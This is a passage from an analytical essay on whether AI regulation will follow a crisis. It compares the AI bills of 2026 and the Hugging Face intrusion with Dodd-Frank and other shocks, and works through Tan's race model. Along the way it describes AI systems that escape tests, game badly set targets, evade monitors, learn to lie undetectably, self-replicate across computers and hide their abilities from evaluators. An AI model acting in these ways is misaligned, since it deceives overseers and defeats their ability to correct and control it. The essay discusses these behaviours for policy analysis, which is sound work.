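| AI Kill Switch Act | Text dated July 13, 2026 | Not the original text | Not passed |
| White House accord | Signed on September 29, 2026 | Yes, in part | Voluntary |
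| SAFE AI Act | Outline of November 19, 2026 | Yes, in part | Full text still to come |

### Five months after other shocks

Congress passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy. At a stage comparable to the AI debate in early December, Obama had just taken office and his Treasury was still more than four months from publishing its white paper. Anyone who had judged the collapse's effect on financial regulation at that point would have been badly wrong.

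Lehman is only one possible comparison, and it is the most encouraging one for people who expect the incidents to lead to a law.

| Event | What Congress had done about five months later | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998 | Suspended new CFTC rules for swaps | Exempted most swaps in 2000 |
| Rescue of Bear Stearns, March 2008 | Created a stronger regulator for the GSEs | Passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, after a much larger shock |
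| Lehman's bankruptcy, September 2008 | Funded the bank rescue, but passed no regulatory reform | Passed Dodd-Frank in 2010 |
| Failure of Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | Held hearings, but passed no major law | No major law |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Considered several bills, but passed none | Not yet known |

Congress passed the GSE law about four and a half months after the Bear Stearns rescue, so five months can be enough time to pass a law. But the AI bills of 2026 had no comparable history of votes, and the president opposed regulation. Their failure to pass by December is therefore weak evidence about whether they will pass later.

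Five months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the lack of legislation would have looked the same as the delay after Lehman's collapse. The intrusion at Hugging Face is otherwise more like Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Both did limited damage and left the industry's most powerful companies with their money and most of their influence. After Lehman, unemployment kept rising for a year, which maintained the pressure on Congress. Repeated AI incidents could create similar pressure, as Kingdon found that repeated aviation accidents did. Several developers have already reported AI incidents.

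The incidents were not enough to produce a federal safety law within five months, and several governments did not need them to pass AI laws. It is not yet known whether they will prove necessary for a strong federal law. If one passes, the best evidence of their influence would be provisions that match what went wrong, such as a duty to report attacks that begin during a company's own tests, combined with votes from members who had opposed such rules before July.

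If a federal AI law took as long as Dodd-Frank, it would pass in about May 2028, while Trump was still president. If he vetoed it and Congress lacked the votes to override him, the law would have to wait until his successor took office in January 2029, thirty months after the intrusion.

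## Should AI governance wait for a warning shot?

A person can expect legislatures to pass strong AI laws only after a disaster and still think it a mistake to wait for one. Waiting works only if a warning arrives in time, does damage that people can recover from, and leads legislators to the right conclusion. The banking record gives some support to the expectation but much less to waiting, because the earlier warnings led to little and the crisis that finally moved Congress cost trillions of dollars.

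### The case for expecting a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument that a crisis will make binding international agreements on AI possible. The think tank Chatham House published it four months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The paper argues that such agreements are close to impossible at present. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and has no reason to let a treaty constrain what it can regulate itself. China cannot let outsiders inspect its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Smaller powers worry more about losing access to the technology than about its dangers. Regulators everywhere depend on the companies for most of what they know.

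The governments want different things, so better-organised summits cannot fix this. A crisis might, if it made doing nothing worse for them than cooperating. Officials would have less time to argue, and opponents would find it harder to block a decision.

The 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl is one of their precedents. Cold War rivalry had blocked binding agreements on nuclear safety, but five months after the explosion governments adopted two conventions, the first on warning other countries of an accident and the second on helping a country after an accident. Three Mile Island, seven years earlier, had led to no such treaty. But the 1986 conventions did not restrict how anyone built or ran a reactor.

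Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the 2008 crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once. The crisis hurt all the major economies, people understood how it spread, the institutions needed to respond already existed, and emergency powers let officials act without the usual approvals. COVID-19 was also a global emergency but met few of these conditions. Governments disputed where the virus had come from, scientific advice became a partisan issue, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its guidance. The pandemic produced few lasting international arrangements.

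This account oversimplifies 2008. Several members of the Basel Committee felt the crisis mainly through scarcer credit and weaker exports, yet they agreed to Basel III. Congress passed Dodd-Frank before the official inquiry had reported on the causes. Governments used emergency powers to rescue the banks, but the reforms went through ordinary votes almost two years later. The best-supported condition is that institutions already existed, since the Basel Committee had a standard to revise and members who were used to bargaining with each other.

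Their third case, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, looks most like the AI incidents of 2026. The malicious software locked computers and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain responded by centralising its handling of cyber emergencies. Internationally, the attack helped governments clarify which targets should be off limits, but it led to few new arrangements because no institution had the authority or a plan ready. On this evidence, a limited technical incident can improve one country's defences without leading to a treaty.

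All three case studies begin with a crisis, so they cannot show how often governments adopt binding rules without one. The EU adopted its AI Act, which applies across 27 countries, without a disaster first. But the Act does little to settle the rivalry between the United States and China, the deadlock Wilkinson and colleagues most want to break.

### Who reads an incident as a warning

People can take a near miss as evidence that the danger is real or that the safeguards work, because the worst did not happen. The nuclear industry took the second view of Three Mile Island. A developer whose model escapes from a test but is caught can also argue that its safeguards worked, fix the flaw and carry on.

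Even when an AI system causes serious harm, people may not understand why. Suppose a system that balances a region's electricity supply cuts off several towns to meet a target that its operators set badly. People first blame a storm. The utility then finds a software fault, which the software supplier blames on the utility's setup. Months later, investigators establish that the system had learned to cut off small towns to meet its target, but by then most people have stopped following the story. Many who do read the investigators' report conclude only that the utility should change its software supplier.

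Some campaigners conclude that public education has to come first. They argue that people will recognise the blackout as an example of a system pursuing a badly chosen target only if they already understand how that can happen. On this view, an incident mostly activates beliefs that people formed earlier, so persuasion that starts after the incident will have little effect.

The financial crisis suggests that very large losses with a fairly clear cause can persuade people who weren't already prepared to agree. Treasury officials had rejected the warnings and helped exempt swaps from regulation in 2000, but they changed their minds after AIG nearly collapsed. The crisis was a disaster, though, and the effect of an incident that does limited harm probably depends much more on what people already believe.

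A disaster in one country can serve as a warning in another. Around 1960, the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, because American regulators had not approved it for sale. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The victims were visible, the cause was clear, the Food and Drug Administration already existed, and a senator already had a drug bill under way. An AI incident that met all those conditions could also lead to a law, but the incidents of 2026 met few of them.

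It is hard to say whether a series of incidents would help. Kingdon found that air crashes close together drew more attention than single ones. But people also get used to things, and if each incident is only slightly worse than the last, they may never notice the danger increasing, even if someone who had missed the previous two years would be horrified.

### Warnings that come late or stop coming

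Early, weak AI systems that misbehave are likely to do so clumsily, in ways that people notice and correct. More capable systems are better at predicting what their developers are looking for and which actions will be detected, so they may cause fewer visible incidents whether or not their aims have improved. Training can add to the problem, because penalising a model for every detected lie may teach it either not to lie or to tell only lies that its developer cannot detect.

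A fall in the number of incidents is then hard to interpret. Suppose a company's models attempt something forbidden 100 times in a year, and its monitors catch 60 of the attempts. The next year the monitors catch 10. If they are still catching 60 percent of attempts, the models made only about 17, and the company has made great progress. But if the models have learned to avoid the monitors, they may have made 100 attempts again and hidden 90.

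Bank supervisors made a similar mistake before 2008. They accepted lower capital requirements under Basel II because data from good years made banks look safe, even though the danger was growing.

The worry applies to some kinds of warning more than others. People who use AI to commit crimes will keep causing incidents however well the models themselves behave. Researchers can try to provoke misbehaviour under controlled conditions instead of waiting for it, and their methods may improve along with the models. A system may also overestimate its abilities and fail in public. So some warnings will probably continue, but an absence of warnings about hidden misbehaviour would not be reassuring.

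If dangerous AI systems arrived two years after the first clear warning, a law that took 22 months to pass, as Dodd-Frank did, would be in place only two months before them, and its detailed rules would come too late. The faster the technology improves, the earlier a warning has to come to be useful.

### The race model and its cancellation effect

Competition could also stop a warning from changing anyone's behaviour. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy takes nearly all the benefit. If the system does not share its makers' aims, both sides suffer the same catastrophe.

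Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the benefit that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country subtracts one from the other. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A country therefore prefers to deploy first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

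For example, suppose the winner takes everything, AGI is worth 20, deploying costs 8, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each country expects to lose 12 by deploying first, but does so anyway because it expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys instead. Tan calls the range of AGI values in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 10, above which going first is better than coming second, to 35, above which deploying is worthwhile in itself.

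The table shows what different lessons from a warning shot would do to the example.

| What each country believes | Deploying first | Coming second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: a catastrophe costs 100 | −12 | −20 | 8 |
| A catastrophe costs 200 | −32 | −40 | 8 |
| A catastrophe costs 100, but the chance of safety is only 50% | −48 | −50 | 2 |
| A catastrophe costs 100; own system 80% safe, rival's 70% | −12 | −30 | 18 |
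| A catastrophe costs 200; own system 80% safe, rival's 70% | −32 | −60 | 28 |

If the warning only makes a catastrophe seem worse, the advantage of going first stays at 8, and the suicide region grows to span 10 to 60. If each country also trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, the warning speeds up the race by giving each more reason to keep the other from deploying. Tan therefore expects warning shots to have little effect unless they lead governments to change the payoffs.

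The third row shows a way out that Tan's discussion of warning shots omits. An accident may teach people not only that a catastrophe would be damaging, but also that their systems are less safe than they thought. A lower chance of safety makes the prize less likely, which weakens the incentive to race. In this example, neither country would gain from going first if both came to believe that the chance of safety was below 40 percent.

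The result also depends on the assumption that if one country waits, its rival will deploy. If both waited, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 12. A country that was sure its rival would wait would still deploy if it put the loss from a catastrophe at 10, because it would expect to gain 6, but it would hold back if it put the loss at 100. A warning that raised the perceived loss from 10 to 100 would therefore make an agreement to wait worth keeping, as long as each side could check on the other. Tan acknowledges that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation under similar conditions, but replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. Which model fits better depends on how far the race has gone, which cannot be determined from the algebra.

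The argument also depends on assuming that the two sides are equally exposed to the catastrophe, that they do not mind risk for its own sake, and that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. If the loser got half the benefit, there would be no advantage in going first. Tan argues that the cancellation effect would persist with more competitors. But companies in one country, unlike rival countries, have a government that can impose the same rule on all of them at once.

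Banks had a comparable problem before 2008. A cautious bank lost business to its rivals during the boom and still suffered in the crash those rivals caused. Fear of a crash did not make enough banks careful, and capital requirements worked by constraining all the competing banks at once.

Tan proposes two remedies of this kind. A government could require any developer to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit should be twice the cost of catastrophe to one side, or 200 in the example, so that the developer accounts for the harm to both sides and is as cautious as society would want. Tan concedes that nobody could post a sum equal to the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still help. Alternatively, the winner could promise the loser a share of the benefit, which would have to be about 42 percent in the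 example.

### How close is the comparison with 2008?

Dodd-Frank followed the collapse of 2008, which was the disaster itself and not a warning shot. The closest banking came to a warning shot was the near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, after which Congress loosened the rules. Continental Illinois in 1984 and Bear Stearns in March 2008 could also count as warnings, but none of the three led to rules that could have stopped the collapse. Three cases are not many, but they are more relevant than Dodd-Frank to a strategy of waiting for a warning.

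Societies can also recover from a banking crisis. Governments stopped the panic by lending, guaranteeing debts and buying shares in banks, which gave Congress time to write a law. Some AI disasters would also be recoverable, such as the failure of a model that many hospitals and payment systems rely on, but others might not be. Nobody can take back an engineered virus once it has spread, and it could be very difficult to remove an AI system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Anyone who waits for the first serious event is assuming that societies can recover from it.

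The firms that failed in 2008 were fairly easy to identify. People argued for years about the deeper causes, but Lehman's bankruptcy was public and AIG's contracts were on paper. With AI, the companies hold most of the records. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack within days, but legislators complained that it had taken about a week to find out. A company with less to gain from candour might say nothing, and a victim might never learn that an AI system was responsible.

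Before the 2008 crisis, banking already had central banks, deposit insurers and examiners with legal access to banks' books. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up mostly rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, which makes a fast response to an AI crisis less likely. But regulators don't always use the powers they have. The Federal Reserve left its power over abusive mortgages unused before the crisis.

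The most important difference between 2008 and an AI incident may be the strength of the firms afterward. The largest banks needed public money in 2008, which damaged their reputation and gave the government power over them. An AI developer might lose no customers after an incident. The government could become more dependent on the company, because its engineers would know best how to stop the system. The industry would then keep its money and influence, as the largest banks did after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

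AI companies might need rescuing if investors lost faith in them, and the government could attach conditions to its help, as it did when it took over most of Continental Illinois. But legislators responding to a financial crash would probably focus on protecting lenders and savers, and would have no particular reason to require safety tests.

AI is easier to regulate than finance in one respect, because the industry is divided over which rules to accept rather than united in opposition. Anthropic endorsed California's law before any major incident, and several developers have called for federal rules of some kind, though these companies want rules that suit them.

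### Acting before an event

Legislatures can pass strict laws in calm times, but these are usually narrow and have organised supporters. Small banks backed the Bank Holding Company Act, and it still took about twenty years to pass. AI regulation has similar possible allies, including companies that hackers attack, insurers who would have to pay for the damage, and developers who already take costly precautions and would like their competitors to do the same. State laws add to the pressure for federal regulation, because a company facing several different sets of rules may prefer a single federal one. In return for its support, though, the company could seek weaker rules, as in the dispute over whether federal law should override state laws.

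Standards and executive powers avoid most of the veto points in Congress. The Basel Committee added a capital requirement for market risk in 1996 without a crisis, and American regulators greatly expanded their rules in the 1960s and 1970s. But officials can reverse direction just as easily. The Basel Committee accepted lower requirements in Basel II, and each administration since 2019 has rewritten the guidance on designating non-banks. An AI safety institute that depends on one government's goodwill could lose its role just as quickly.

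A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. Opponents may accept such a rule more readily, because it won't bind them if the danger never appears. Under existing banking rules, for example, a bank must hold more capital once its score for systemic importance reaches a set level, and no new vote is needed.

A rule's trigger determines how long the government must wait to use it. If the trigger is a number of deaths, as in one part of the AI Kill Switch Act, the government must wait for a disaster. A trigger based on a model's capabilities or the lack of a safety certificate lets the government act before anyone is hurt. Tan similarly argues that a fine due only after an existential catastrophe is worthless, because nobody would be left to collect it.

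Banking also shows how triggers fail. When regulators let banks estimate their own risks, the banks reached very different figures for the same mortgages. AI developers that measured their own models' abilities would be similarly tempted to score them low. Legislators can also move a trigger once the danger seems remote, as Congress did in 2018 when it raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter supervision.

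The remaining option is to draft a law in advance and wait until it has the votes to pass. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had a draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of coolant gases, years before countries agreed to it in Kigali in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues think a useful draft settles its main obligations beforehand, has parts that governments can adapt to the event, and relies on existing enforcement bodies.

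The financial reforms show that having legislation drafted before a crisis helps but isn't essential. Congress had most of a bill on the GSEs by 2008 because it had debated them for years, but Warren had proposed her consumer agency only a year before Lehman failed, and the Volcker rule came even later. Opponents of regulation can also take advantage of a crisis if they are better prepared, as supporters of the swaps exemption were after the Long-Term Capital Management crisis.

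### Chatham House's measures in a worked case

Suppose an AI agent spreads through rented computers in a dozen countries, and one country suspects an attack by a rival. The table shows how several measures that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would help, with a rough banking counterpart for each.

| Measure in place beforehand | Use in this crisis | Banking counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency channels between companies and governments | Officials learn which systems the agent has reached | Supervisors' access to banks' records |
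| Emergency powers with a stated trigger | Officials can demand data and restrict operations at once | The 1991 exception for systemic risk |
| Shutdown mechanisms built into AI systems | Companies stop the copies they control | The FDIC's procedure for closing a bank |
| Private lines between rival governments | The suspected country can explain before anyone retaliates | Central bankers' regular meetings |
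| Joint investigation by several governments | They publish one account of the cause | The official inquiry after 2008 |
| A draft agreement | Negotiators start from a text | The Basel standards |

Several of these measures would be useful even without a crisis. Better reporting helps companies fix small faults, and a private line between governments reduces the danger from any misunderstanding. Governments can also rehearse the whole response, which costs little and shows where nobody has the authority to act.

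The draft treaty is the weakest part of the plan. Governments would have to agree on its main obligations in advance, but the case for preparing assumes that they cannot agree. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that drafting is easier than signing, since governments can leave enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until later. Those are likely to be the hardest questions to settle, and disagreements over similar details held up the GSE bills for years.

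Their paper calls the approach "explicitly second-best" to agreement before a crisis. It also warns that countries left out of the negotiations after 2008 had rules imposed on them. A small country may therefore want to prepare for an AI crisis even if it can do little to prevent one, because the countries with drafts and experts are likely to write the rules.

### What can go wrong with preparing for a crisis

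People may draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. A government that sees an AI agent break into a foreign company might decide to restrict such agents, or it might decide to get better ones before its rivals do. In Tan's model, a country that thinks it is more careful than its rival would choose the second option. Preparation can make a good response more likely, but people who favour the other response can prepare too.

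The response may also reach far beyond the event. A group of American politicians and former officials had argued since the late 1990s for removing Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. Iraq had no part in the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the attacks made Americans afraid of worse ones, and some members of the group now held senior posts. President Bush's administration argued that Iraq might give terrorists chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and invaded in 2003. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons.

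The supporters of the war had a solution ready, allies in office and a frightened public. In Kingdon's terms they were successful policy entrepreneurs, and his model doesn't require the solution to fit the problem. Supporters of strict AI rules could likewise use a disaster that had little to do with the dangers they fear. They might get a law passed that stopped useful work without making anyone safer, and its failure would discredit them for years.

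A president can start a war much faster than Congress can pass a law, so the comparison has limits. It is also somewhat encouraging, because officials in 2001 considered attacks that might kill far more people, not just more hijackings. This suggests that a limited AI disaster could lead governments to take larger dangers seriously. The safeguard is to restrict emergency powers in the law that creates them. Wilkinson and colleagues want judicial limits and transparency, and an expiry date would help too. Romano's objection to permanent crisis laws applies more strongly to powers over a technology that may look very different in five years.

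Advocates can also lose credibility by calling every incident a warning shot. If they announce twenty warnings in two years and no disaster follows, the public will reasonably discount the next one. Saying nothing until something terrible happens would be no better. Birkland's approach to focusing events suggests stating in advance what would count as a warning shot. An AI safety institute could publish a list of findings that would justify stricter rules, such as evidence that a model hides its abilities from evaluators or attacks an outside network without instructions. It could also list findings that would justify relaxing the rules.

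If every incident report leads to calls for a shutdown, companies will have more reason to describe incidents as minor and to disclose only what the law requires.
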